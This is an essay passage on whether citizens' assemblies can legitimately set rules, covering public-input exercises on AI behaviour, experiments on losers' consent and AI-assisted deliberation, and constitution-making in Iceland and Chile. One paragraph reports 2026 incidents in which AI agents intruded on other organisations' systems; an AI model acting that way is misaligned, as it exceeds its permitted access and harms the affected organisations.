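Anthropic came closer to building a public's conclusions into a model. In 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to collect principles for AI behaviour from about 1,000 Americans, then trained an experimental model on those principles. In some areas, this model was less biased than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. As a result of the exercise, Anthropic later added a principle about respecting people with disabilities to the rules for its Claude models. But the company chose the exercise, the training method and which principle to keep, so this was also selective adoption.

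When Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026, a small internal team wrote the new one with advice from outside experts and from the model. Landemore criticises the company for not involving the public. In 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped for, but those users did not deliberate with one another or vote on any rules.

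In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to experiment with ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules in response, but the company decided which changes to make.

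A company can make a public vote binding. In 2009, Facebook promised to follow user votes on its policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, 88% of voters opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Only about 669,000 people had voted, and the threshold required around 300 million, so Facebook made the changes anyway. The threshold was so high that users had almost no chance of winning a binding vote.

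A company with better rules would still have to bind its future managers as well as its current ones, perhaps through its corporate charter. It would also still be deciding for people who never use its products. Landemore therefore wants governments to provide official standing, money and a commitment to act, and she wants the UN to convene the final global assembly so that the companies don't own it.

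Governments can also start the process themselves. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* cites Engaged California, a state platform where residents deliberate with help from AI about how AI affects work and society. California can't regulate the whole industry, but unlike a company, it answers to voters and can turn some of what residents say into law.

### Which questions about AI to delegate

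An assembly is best suited to questions about values and acceptable risk. Members might decide how much privacy people should give up for better medical research, or whether faster economic growth justifies a small chance of disaster. Experts can describe the consequences, but their training does not entitle them to decide what other people should accept.

A citizens' assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Hendrix mentions several cases in 2026 in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Specialists need to find out how an agent got in within hours or days, and publishing the details could help someone repeat the attack. An assembly that meets over several weekends would be too slow and would have to rely on those specialists anyway. But it could decide who must be told about such an incident, who should pay for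 the damage, and how much evidence of safety a company should provide before releasing a similar agent.

Emergencies need quick decisions, but an assembly can set limits on them in advance. It might let officials order a company to switch off a model for 72 hours without a court's approval, provided they publish their reasons afterwards. The same assembly, or a new one, could later judge whether the officials had kept within those limits. The public would then have someone to hold responsible, which they often lack when officials decide under pressure.

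Values and facts are harder to separate when the question is how much risk to accept. Suppose an assembly decides that companies should delay a model if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 500. If one group of evaluators puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, the rule requires a delay only under the second estimate, so whoever chooses the evaluators effectively makes the decision. The assembly would also need to say who should make the estimate and what companies must do when evaluators disagree.

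## Whether people outside the body accept its result

A global assembly on AI could not force anyone to follow its conclusions, so it would depend on people who took no part to accept them. National governments have courts and police, but they too would struggle if every losing side resisted. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to live with a result "losers' consent", an attitude people can have after a decision without having agreed to anything beforehand.

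Researchers concentrate on people who didn't get the decision they wanted, because those who did tend to call it fair however officials reached it. In South Korea, opponents of the Shin-Kori reactors needed a panel to reconcile them to the result much more than supporters did.

### An invented decision that always goes the wrong way

Most of the evidence comes from scenario experiments, in which people read an invented account of a political decision and rate it. Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week, replacing most other welfare benefits and raising taxes to cover the cost. Supporters then read that Ireland had rejected the scheme, and opponents read that Ireland had adopted it.

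The researchers varied the rest of the story at random. In some versions a citizens' assembly had advised on the question, and the final decision was made either by parliament or by voters in a referendum. Respondents then answered three questions about the fairness of the process and two about their willingness to accept the decision. Because the stories were assigned at random, differences between the groups' average answers should come from the stories. The table shows the averages converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

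| What respondents read | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum decides | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citizens' assembly | 47 | 63 | 55 | 68 |
| Assembly's advice overturned | 50 | 69 | 56 | 70 |
| Assembly's advice followed | 59 | 69 | 63 | 71 |

Averaged over both ways of deciding, an assembly raised perceived fairness by about 10 points and acceptance by 6 when the decision matched its advice. When the decision went against its advice, the assembly still raised perceived fairness by 4 or 5 points but had no clear effect on acceptance. A referendum had larger effects, raising perceived fairness by about 15 points and acceptance by 12.

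Respondents always lost, so when the decision followed an assembly's advice, fellow citizens who had studied the question had recommended against them. They still rated the process as fairer. The assembly does not seem to have persuaded them on the policy, because respondents changed their minds about the payments equally often in all six groups. The result is consistent with the hope that a panel can give opponents a reason to accept a decision they still think is wrong.

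Every overturned assembly in the experiment had agreed with the respondent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ignoring an assembly from the effect of that assembly having agreed with the respondent.

#### Does it matter who overturns the advice?

In British Columbia, a referendum blocked the voting system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. Germann and colleagues expected people to mind less when voters overturned an assembly in this way than when politicians did, but they found no significant difference. Compared with having no assembly, an overturned one raised perceived fairness by 3 points when parliament decided and by 6 when voters did, a gap that could easily be chance.

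The table suggests that the researchers may have dismissed the idea too quickly. Following the assembly's advice instead of overturning it raised perceived fairness by 9 points when parliament decided, but by less than one point when voters did. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in a hundred experiments. The difference is weaker for acceptance, and the researchers had not planned this comparison, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. But it makes sense that people would forgive voters for disagreeing with an assembly more readily than they would forgive politicians.

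#### Who responds to a panel

The gains came from people with little trust in politicians. People who rated their trust above 5 out of 10 thought the process equally fair with or without an assembly, even when its advice prevailed. This is encouraging for governments that want to reach disaffected citizens, but it also means those citizens will notice most if the government ignores the result.

People who completely agreed or disagreed with the payments responded to an assembly about as much as people with milder views did. Lafont's objection to deference is strongest for committed opponents, and this result suggests that a panel can still soften their resistance. But few people have spent their lives campaigning against a basic income, as some have against nuclear power, and those campaigners could react differently.

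### When a panel makes things worse

In Ireland, an assembly whose proposal was rejected did no measurable harm, but Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found harm in Belgium. Their 3,102 respondents in Flanders read invented newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, a panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, such as new cycle lanes, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without a panel.

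Compared with having no panel, adopting both recommendations raised fairness ratings by about 11 points and acceptance by 7 or 8 on the same 100-point scale. Convening the panel but adopting neither recommendation lowered fairness ratings by 11 points and acceptance by 9, and slightly reduced trust in the government.

The Irish and Belgian results may differ because the Belgian government rejected advice it had asked for itself, which could look insincere. The Irish respondents also had the consolation that the overturned assembly had agreed with them. The Irish study tested only people on the losing side, while Belgian respondents got a random mix of measures they liked and disliked. This seems a less plausible explanation, because in Belgium acceptance tended to fall more among people who disliked the measures.

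An older experiment with real money had a similar result to the Belgian one. Van Dijk and Lefevere describe how John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse had one person divide $20 with another, always keeping $17. Recipients who had been allowed to speak before the division thought it less fair than those who had not. People seem to expect their opinion to count when they are asked for it.

In the Belgian experiment, adopting one of the two recommendations also did slightly worse than having no panel, by roughly 3 to 5 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it is the most worrying one for real governments because partial adoption is common. They cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which about half had some of their recommendations implemented and about four in ten had all of them. The experiment gave no reason for the government's choice. A minister who explained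 why one proposal was unaffordable might lose less support, and the researchers suggest testing this next.

### Losing to a lopsided panel

Most panels are somewhat unrepresentative, even after organisers apply quotas, because people decline invitations. Germann tested whether outsiders care. He gave 1,308 Irish residents the same question about a basic income, and parliament again decided against each respondent's view. One group read about no panel, and another read about a panel that closely matched the population. The other four groups read about panels with too many university graduates or too many people who initially disagreed with the respondent, with an excess of either 5 or 20 percentage points. Every panel recommended the decision that parliament then took. The table shows the change compared with having no panel.

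| Panel | Change in fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | +17 | +17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +9 | +5 |
| 5 points too many people from the other side | +8 | +8 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +7 | +5 |
| 20 points too many people from the other side | −1 | −1 |

A 5-point deviation, which is common in practice, removed about half the benefit or more. A 20-point surplus on the other side removed all of it. Respondents had good reason to object, since a surplus of opponents could have produced the recommendation against them. The experiment did not test how people react when a panel leans their way.

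Graduates disliked a panel with too many graduates about as much as other people did. They apparently wanted a fair sample more than extra seats for people like themselves.

Members' opinions seem to matter more than their backgrounds to whether outsiders accept a result, as they did when Kalayci and colleagues asked Britons who would represent them. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background, just whether they agree". The researchers also asked 576 people what else would help show how well a panellist represented them. The most common suggestions, from 27 people, were qualities such as listening and openness. Selection software cannot balance a panel for these qualities, but organisers could let outsiders watch the members at work.

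Germann recommends quotas on opinions about the issue, which few organisers use. His results also give organisers a reason to keep quiet about a skewed panel, since respondents objected to one only because the experiment told them exactly how skewed it was. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, but the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance.

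### How much power people would give a panel

Citizens' assemblies are popular as advisers. *Pew poll asks about citizen assemblies, finds widespread support* (2021) reports that around three-quarters or more of people in each of four countries, including France and the United States, thought it important for their government to create assemblies. About four in ten called it very important. The question described assemblies that make recommendations and offered no alternative to them.

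Evidence on binding panels is less consistent. According to a reader's comment on *Significant support in European countries for citizen assemblies* (2021), 55% of French respondents in another poll wanted assemblies' recommendations to be binding, the lowest share in the four countries surveyed. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2025) found much more caution in the United States, Ireland and Finland. It used conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented designs whose features vary at random, to work out which features they like or dislike. Participants found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy.

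The second method is better evidence about how people would want a panel to work, because they must consider its powers alongside its other features. People who agree in a poll that recommendations should be binding may be expressing little more than annoyance with politicians. The caution also matches the view of theorists who would let panels advise and propose but leave the final decision to someone else.

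People who support assemblies in general may not keep supporting them after an unwelcome result either. For *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed representative samples in 15 Western European countries. Support was higher among people who felt less politically competent and disliked elites. But it often depended on expecting the assembly to produce policies they wanted, according to a summary by People Powered, an organisation that promotes public participation.

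People can also be less favourable to real panels than to the idea of a panel. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of voters examines a ballot measure and publishes its findings for other voters. Across three American states, the average respondent was unsure about these panels or leaned towards distrusting them. Trust was higher among groups that tend to have less political influence, with people of colour more trusting than white people and poor people more trusting than rich people.

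### Does AI make a result harder to accept?

Many people expect less of a deliberation when they hear that AI will help to run it. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising contributions, checking facts and choosing participants. Each person read six descriptions. Three, chosen at random, said that AI tools would do the task, and the other three said that human moderators or translators would. The tasks were otherwise the same.

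Interest in taking part in a deliberation was lower when AI assisted it (40% of responses) than when humans did the same work (47%). The share expecting a good-quality deliberation was also lower with AI, at 48% compared with 57%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". When they asked 761 people why they had shown no interest in AI-assisted deliberation, 45% mentioned fear or distrust of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

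The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference. If an assembly on AI regulation used AI moderators, people worried about AI might therefore be more likely to stay away, and the panel would then lean towards AI's supporters. Outsiders in Germann's experiment objected most to panels that leaned heavily towards one side.

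Respondents in the German experiment did not try the tools. People who do use them can like the results, as participants in the Habermas Machine experiments and users of AI delegates did, but all of those people had agreed to take part. Outsiders will usually know only that AI was involved, so that experiment is the better guide to their first reaction.

Acceptance also depends on how much of the decision the AI makes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in 2020. People saw decisions in public administration as less legitimate when AI was involved, but the difference shrank when it only supported human decision-makers. They consistently regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. AI has improved a great deal since then, so people may now think better of its competence,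 but they may have had other objections too.

#### Letting losers hear the other side

AI might also help people on the losing side accept a decision by showing them why others wanted it. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system that begins with a 45-minute spoken interview about a person's life, work and political beliefs. A language model reads the transcript and predicts how strongly the person would support a proposal. The system then places everyone on a chart by their predicted support and how much relevant experience they described. Users can click on the figure representing a person to hear that person's recorded voice.

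The researchers tested it with 181 Americans and three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Each participant did the interview, explored the chart, did both or did neither. Everyone voted and then learned that the decision had gone against them.

People who saw the chart trusted the decision much more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it much better (by 0.77). They were also more willing to comply with it, but that effect was smaller (0.34) and might have been due to chance. The chart did not measurably change what people thought of the policies, so it seems to have affected their view of the process and of one another.

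The interview made people feel more heard, but it also seems to have reduced the benefit of the chart. Among participants who did the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so were more disappointed to lose. If so, giving people more of a voice could make losing harder to accept, as in the $20 experiment.

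The comparison exaggerates the chart's benefit, because participants who did not see it learned almost nothing about how others had voted or why. A plain list of vote totals and reasons might have had much of the same effect. Several participants asked for such a list in later interviews. One rejected majority support as an explanation, saying "That's not a reason", and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Lafont similarly demands reasons from a panel that publishes only its vote.

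To make every participant lose, the researchers chose which real people's voices appeared on the chart, so that the majority seemed to oppose whatever the participant supported. Experiments often need some deception, and this one could not have studied losers as cleanly without it. But the experiment also shows, more troublingly, that a persuasive display can raise trust in a result that someone has arranged in advance, and a dishonest convenor could use the same method.

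### From answering a survey to living with the result

Accepting an imaginary decision has no practical consequences for respondents. The Irish respondents did not have to pay higher taxes, and the Belgian respondents did not have to live near a new reactor. Germann points out that earlier scenario experiments have generally agreed with field experiments and with studies of real decisions, so the direction of the effects is probably right, though their size is less certain.

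Real effects may be smaller than those in the experiments, because people first have to notice the panel. In an earlier survey, only about half of Irish voters could identify basic features of their Citizens' Assembly, such as its random selection. In the first Irish experiment, 22% of respondents could not correctly say whether an assembly had been involved, even though they had read about it minutes earlier. The findings held among people who remembered everything, but a government cannot count on the public to read its account that carefully.

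Each respondent in these experiments read about only one decision, so the results could not show whether anger builds up when a government repeatedly ignores its panels. Germann and colleagues warn that repeated disappointments might cause a backlash even though a single one did not.

Average scores are also a poor guide to the views of the people most likely to resist. Acceptance might rise by 6 points because everyone softens slightly or because a few people change their minds completely. If 2% of losers would blockade a building site, a government needs to know what those people think, and a survey of about 1,300 people includes too few of them to find out.

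Even a perfect measure of acceptance would not establish that a body has a right to decide. Germann writes that legitimacy "fundamentally constitutes a belief", a reasonable definition for studying public opinion, but his results show why legitimacy cannot be only a belief. A convenor who hid a 20-point surplus of opponents on the panel might keep the full 17-point gain in perceived fairness, while one who disclosed it would lose the whole gain. The panel would be equally skewed either way, and the losers would have the same grounds for complaint whether or not they knew about the surplus.

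Acceptance still matters to anyone who has to govern. When losers reject a decision, the government has to enforce it, renegotiate it or give it up, and each option has drawbacks for people on both sides. Rejection can also alert others to a real fault. The Belgians who were resentful had seen the government ask a panel for advice and then disregard it without explanation, and the Irish who marked a panel down had seen that it was lopsided. A convenor who meets such resistance should check the process for faults before trying to make the result look more attractive.

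People can also accept a decision while still opposing it. One of Fulay and colleagues' participants, who had neither done the interview nor seen the chart, said of the result, "I have to honor and respect it. Can I protest it?" and answered yes. Pettit asks for something close to this from citizens under a legitimate government, and any panel could probably expect no more from people who dislike its decision.

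## What holds once the body has dissolved

People who keep opposing a decision need someone to take their objections to. Voters can question a government and remove it at the next election, but the 471-member Shin-Kori panel disbanded in October 2017, and the reactors it voted to finish have a design life of 60 years. If the decision turns out badly, nobody can vote the panel out, and its former members have no official standing to explain or revise the decision.

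There is an old argument that a body can do better work because it is about to dissolve, although this looks like a serious defect. The argument comes from the history of constituent assemblies, which usually dissolve after writing a constitution.

### Rule-makers who will not rule

Politicians who write electoral rules have to compete under them. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, the political theorist Jon Elster points out that a large party can impose a system that favours large parties, as happened in Spain in 1931, while a coalition of small parties can impose a proportional one. For this reason, his *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) recommends that specially convened assemblies write constitutions and that ordinary legislatures have no central role in ratifying them.

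Dissolution may not be enough if members can go on to hold the offices they have just created. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Benjamin Franklin proposed that senators receive no salary, because several young delegates would probably become senators and he feared that people would accuse the convention of making jobs for its own members. The motion failed by five votes to six. In May 1791, France's constituent assembly unanimously adopted Robespierre's motion to bar its members from the next legislature, though Elster suspects that many voted for it because they were afraid of looking selfish. The ban also kept the people who knew the new constitution best out of the legislature that had to make it work, and the constitution collapsed within a year.

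The case for re-election depends on voters being able to tell who caused a bad result, and on politicians wanting to keep their jobs. It hardly applies to people chosen by lot, because most of them never wanted office. The case for dissolution depends on power under the new rules being the main temptation, and on members working hard with no career to protect. It applies better to people chosen by lot, but they can have other interests in the outcome. At Philadelphia, Oliver Ellsworth held federal debt and no state debt, and argued that the new government should take over federal debts only. A panellist who worked for a reactor's builder would have a similar interest, and dissolving the panel would not remove it.

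Members who will never meet again also have less reason to keep their promises. In Philadelphia, the large states accepted equal representation in the Senate on condition that the Senate could not amend money bills, but the delegates later restored that power. Elster (2015) notes that trades can hold in assemblies that also legislate, because their members expect to go on working together. Legislators who broke such a deal would face retaliation from colleagues whose votes they needed.

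Dissolution therefore protects outsiders from members who want power, but not from careless or dishonest ones. Punishing members afterwards would do little to help outsiders because the decision would still stand, so a way to change the decision would be more useful to them.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought the dead should have no power over the living. In a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must pass it on free of burdens. He reasoned that a man has no natural right to make the next occupier of his land pay his debts, and that a generation has no such right either because it is only a collection of individuals.

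Jefferson then calculated how long a generation lasts. He reasoned that a majority can bind a society only until half of the people who were adults at the time have died. In a society based on French mortality tables, half of the 348,417 people over 21 would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should then expire. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force and not of right". Longer lives would extend the limit, to 31 years if everyone became an adult at 18 and died at 80.

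Jefferson argued that letting the living repeal any law they dislike is not equivalent to giving laws an expiry date, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representatives are often corrupt or captured by factions, and every proposal faces obstacles. Suppose any bill needs the support of 60% of legislators. A law that 55% of them want to abolish survives if they have to repeal it, but lapses if they have to renew it.

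Madison saw that the obstacles to repealing a law can also prevent its renewal. A law that 55% want to keep lapses if renewal takes 60%. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), he warned that most property rights would disappear unless legislators renewed the laws behind them in time. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would have less reason to work and invest. A constitution that expired could leave the country with no government, and frequent revision would create new factions and deprive the government of the respect that people give to old institutions.

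Madison also argued that the living owe something to the dead, because the dead improved the land and people who enjoy the improvements should bear some of the cost. A country may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed its people for generations, and 19 years may be too short to repay the debt. His test was that later generations should not owe more than they had gained.

He added that Jefferson's principle proves too much. In Jefferson's own example, 10,675 people turn 21 every year, so ten years after a vote about three in ten adults would be living under a law they had never voted on. That is acceptable only if people can assent tacitly, and Madison inferred such assent wherever they expressed no dissent. But if tacit assent can last ten years, it is hard to see why it cannot last 20.

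Tacit assent is the weak point in Madison's reply. Silence can mean that people approve, that they have given up, or that they have never thought about it. It is better evidence of approval where changing the law is reasonably easy, and Jefferson's complaint was that repeal is hard. Madison still liked Jefferson's principle as a restraint on governments that burden their successors, and a government can follow it without letting every law expire.

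### Ulysses and the voters who come later

A different defence of old constitutions treats them as promises that a people makes to itself. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza's comparison of Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore unlawful royal commands. Similarly, a calm public might use a constitution to protect free speech from its own future panics.

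The comparison is less convincing when the people who did the tying are dead. Elster, who had helped popularize it, came to doubt it after the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that people in politics only try to bind others.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow a convention to settle matters before later citizens can consent. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding. If each generation had to argue about the procedure first, it might never reach any other question. Fixed procedural rules therefore give later generations a power they would otherwise lack.

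The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that Ulysses and a bill of rights both rule out particular decisions, which is different from choosing a procedure. Ulysses was sane when he gave the order and expected to be mad later, whereas a later majority that disagrees with the people who wrote a constitution may be just as sane as they were. The crew had exact instructions, but judges have to interpret vague principles, so the result depends on their own judgement. If the worry is a brief panic, Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would be enough.

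Kis accepts both differences but notes that Waldron's objections would also condemn elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. Members of parliament also use their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens. Kis thinks even people who don't expect to go mad can have good reason to bind themselves to a procedure, if it tends to produce better decisions than the alternatives. The arrangement remains self-government as long as citizens ultimately control the officials and the laws treat every citizen with equal concern. The second condition gives a reason to protect minorities' rights, since a group that the majority can mistreat at will is ruled by the majority rather than governing itself.

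This is a good defence of lasting procedures, but a weaker one of a one-off panel. A panel that chooses the country's power stations leaves its successors with less to decide than one that recommends how to choose them.

It also makes the founding act less important than it seems. A vote in 1787 can explain how a constitution began, but nobody who took part is alive to be bound by it. If the constitution has authority now, it must be because living people still accept it and could change it if they stopped. By this standard, a panel's conclusion could also keep its authority after the panel dissolves, as long as somebody who answers to the public keeps choosing to uphold it.

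### Iceland's unfinished constitution

Iceland's 1944 constitution was supposed to be temporary. It was largely Denmark's constitution with a president in place of the king, and in 1949 Iceland's first president called it "a mended garment, originally made for another country". Parliament kept promising to replace it. After the banks collapsed in 2008, protesters forced out the government, and the next government let the public choose people to write a new constitution.

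In November 2010, 950 randomly chosen residents of Iceland spent a day discussing what the constitution should contain. Later that month, voters elected 25 drafters from 522 candidates, none of whom could hold public office. The Supreme Court annulled the election over the secrecy and security of the ballots, although nobody suspected fraud. Parliament then appointed the winners to a "Constitutional Council" instead of holding another vote. The legal scholar Björg Thorarensen thinks this deprived the drafters of the popular legitimacy they had started with and made them look like a political body. The council was the smallest constituent assembly on record, according to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*.

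The council published its drafts every week, considered 323 formal proposals from the public, and approved a complete constitution by 25 votes to none after less than four months. In an October 2012 referendum, 67% of voters supported it on a turnout of 49%, so about a third of the electorate voted yes. Voters were asked whether the draft should be the basis of a new constitution. *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"* (nordics.info) notes that this wording suggested parliament could still alter it.

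Parliament never voted on the bill. Gylfason, a former member of the council, blames the Speaker in *Chain of Legitimacy* (2016) for not calling a vote even though 32 of the 63 members of parliament had declared their support in writing. The website nordics.info gives more weight to academics' doubts about whether the draft was legally coherent, and describes a compromise that ended work on it before the 2013 election. The next government felt no obligation to continue.

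By then the council had dissolved, which made its draft hard to defend. Parliament had recalled the members for four days in March 2012 to answer questions, and 21 came. Before the referendum, former members toured the country at their own expense to explain the text. Later, a parliamentary committee asked a group of lawyers to improve the wording without changing the substance. According to Gylfason, the lawyers wrote that the council had intended to leave existing property rights in natural resources untouched, which would have suited the owners of fishing vessels. Former members objected that they had not intended this. Gylfason is hardly neutral, but the dispute shows how a text's meaning can be contested when the body that wrote it has dissolved and left nobody with the authority to interpret it.

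The draft never became law, but it has kept some moral force. A deliberative poll in 2019, part of a new attempt at revision, found that the public still generally supported the draft but disagreed with parts of it. In 2022, people sprayed "Where is the constitution?" on walls around Reykjavík. *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið* (Guðmundsdóttir, June 2026) still objected that the drafters had mostly been celebrities and activists, chosen while the country was in shock.

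Meanwhile, the temporary constitution has lasted more than 80 years. Officials and courts use it every day, so in that sense Icelanders accept it, but two-thirds of those who voted in 2012 wanted to replace it. Madison would infer assent only where people had expressed no dissent, and these voters had expressed it. Two successive parliaments, with an election between them, must approve any amendment. Iceland can therefore amend its constitution, but only through politicians who have little reason to do so.

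### Chile's two rejected drafts

Chile gave voters the final decision. In October 2020, after a year of mass protests, 78% voted to replace the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980. Voters also chose to have a fully elected convention write the new one. The convention had equal representation of men and women, reserved 17 of its 155 seats for indigenous peoples, and included many independents. Its members could not stand for elected office until a year after it ended, a milder version of Robespierre's rule.

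| Body | Who drafted | Approval inside | What happened outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland's council, 2011 | 25 people, elected and then appointed by parliament | 25 to 0 | 67% in favour in 2012, but parliament never voted |
| Chile's convention, 2021–22 | 155 elected members | Two-thirds needed for each article | 62% against in September 2022 |
| Chile's council, 2023 | 51 elected members, working from a draft by 24 experts chosen by Congress | 33 to 17 | 56% against in December 2023 |

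Left-wing and independent members dominated Chile's convention, and the right held too few seats to block anything. About twice as many people voted on the convention's draft as had voted to elect its members, because voting had become compulsory. The convention had dissolved two months before the vote on the draft, on the day it delivered the text, so it could not respond to criticism. In August the governing parties, which supported the draft, promised to amend it if voters approved it.

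The second attempt had more experts and tighter limits, but this time the right held enough seats to pass articles alone. Voters rejected that draft too. The 78% who had wanted a new constitution had not agreed on what it should contain. Both bodies were elected, which gave them a better claim to represent the public than most citizens' assemblies have, yet each wrote a constitution that suited the side that had won its election.

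The two defeats left Pinochet's constitution in force, though parliaments had amended it heavily since the return to democracy. The results don't show that Chileans endorsed it, because each ballot offered only one alternative. But the present arrangement has more authority than its origins give it, because voters could reject the replacements and Congress could keep amending the old text. In August 2022, Congress made amendments easier by lowering the required majority to four-sevenths.

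### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Future generations cannot vote in a referendum or protest against a draft. Elster observes that people who write a constitution legislate mainly for those who have no representatives in the room. Emmelhainz (2018), in *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, argues that a government that ignores the future citizens its decisions will govern can be only partly legitimate. Because those citizens will be able to reverse many decisions, they most need someone to speak for them when a decision will be hard to undo.

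Future Design, a research programme led by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, gives this job to a living person. In a laboratory experiment that Saijo, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three played in sequence, each representing a generation. Each group could take a larger payment that reduced what the next group could earn, or a smaller one that did not. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of future generations. Of the groups without this proxy, 28% chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% of the groups with one.

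This is a large effect for such a simple change. But everyone in the game knew that later groups wanted more money. With a nuclear reactor, later generations inherit both the electricity and the waste, and two honest proxies could disagree about which matters more to them. Participants may also have gone along with the proxy because they could tell what the researchers hoped to see.

The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the method on real policy in 2015 by asking some residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060. This can widen a discussion, but people in 2060 cannot dismiss or correct whoever speaks for them. A proxy is therefore better suited to raising objections than to casting a deciding vote.

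### Remedies and what they cost

A body can record its reasons so that its successors can tell whether those reasons still apply. If a panel supported a reactor because solar power was expensive, a fall in solar prices would be a reason to reconsider. Iceland's council published a commentary with its draft, but that did not prevent the dispute over what the council had meant.

Publishing every debate as it happens creates a different problem, because members may be less willing to change their minds in public. Madison believed that the Philadelphia convention would have failed if it had met in public, because members would have felt obliged to stick to positions they had taken openly. Elster found no publicly expressed change of mind in the records of the French assembly of 1789, which met before an audience, though he may have missed an example in some 20,000 pages. A panel can reduce this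 problem by deliberating in private and publishing its reasons at the end, but outsiders then have to trust that those were the real reasons.

An expiry date forces a new decision but brings the uncertainty that Madison described. It suits a surveillance rule better than a permit to run a power station, because investors would not build a station if the permit might lapse after five years. A compulsory review is milder, because the decision stands unless somebody changes it, but a government can easily ignore a review. Elster also suggests delaying the start of a new constitution, so that its authors cannot be sure how it will affect them. He admits that this is seldom practical, because countries usually write constitutions in a crisis.

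Reconvening the panel lets its members say what they meant, as Iceland's did. But some will have moved away or lost interest, and those who return may have changed their minds. Participants in America in One Room had moved most of the way back to their old policy views within ten months. A newly drawn panel would better test whether the conclusion still persuades people, but it would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

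Amendment rules determine how much power past majorities keep. Elster points out that a simple majority can typically adopt a constitution that only a larger majority can amend. If 51% adopt a rule that takes two-thirds to change, years later 34% can keep it in force against everybody else. Requiring the same majority for adoption as for amendment would remove this unfairness, but many constitutions would never pass.

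Rules that are easier to change can last longer. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and found that flexible ones tended to survive longer, probably because people could amend them instead of replacing them. They also estimated that half of all constitutions last no more than 19 years, which is also Jefferson's figure.

#### A council that stays

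The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of fewer than 80,000 people often called East Belgium, has a permanent Citizens' Council that follows up the work of temporary citizens' assemblies. The region's parliament voted unanimously in 2019 to create the council. Its 24 members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. The council chooses topics and convenes assemblies of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. New council members come from past assemblies.

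When an assembly finishes, its members discuss their recommendations in public with members of parliament and the responsible minister. The politicians must later say which recommendations they will follow and explain any rejections. The council then monitors whether they keep their promises. Iceland's former drafters had to do similar work unpaid and without any official role.

The arrangement takes some control over the agenda away from politicians and gives it to 24 people whom the public did not elect. A permanent council also needs staff and money, and the people in it could come to care about its survival. Rotating the members limits that risk, but may leave the permanent staff knowing the most about how the system works. Parliament keeps the final decision, so the council can expose a broken promise but cannot force anyone to keep it. The model may also be harder to run in a large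 country, where a far smaller share of people would know anyone who had served.

### When nobody can undo the decision

All these remedies depend on successors still being able to do something different. They can close a finished reactor early, at a high cost, but they cannot bring back an extinct species, and a country that has given up its means of resisting a ruler may not get them back. When a decision cannot be reversed, reasons, reviews and recalled panels can show that it was a mistake without helping anyone correct it.

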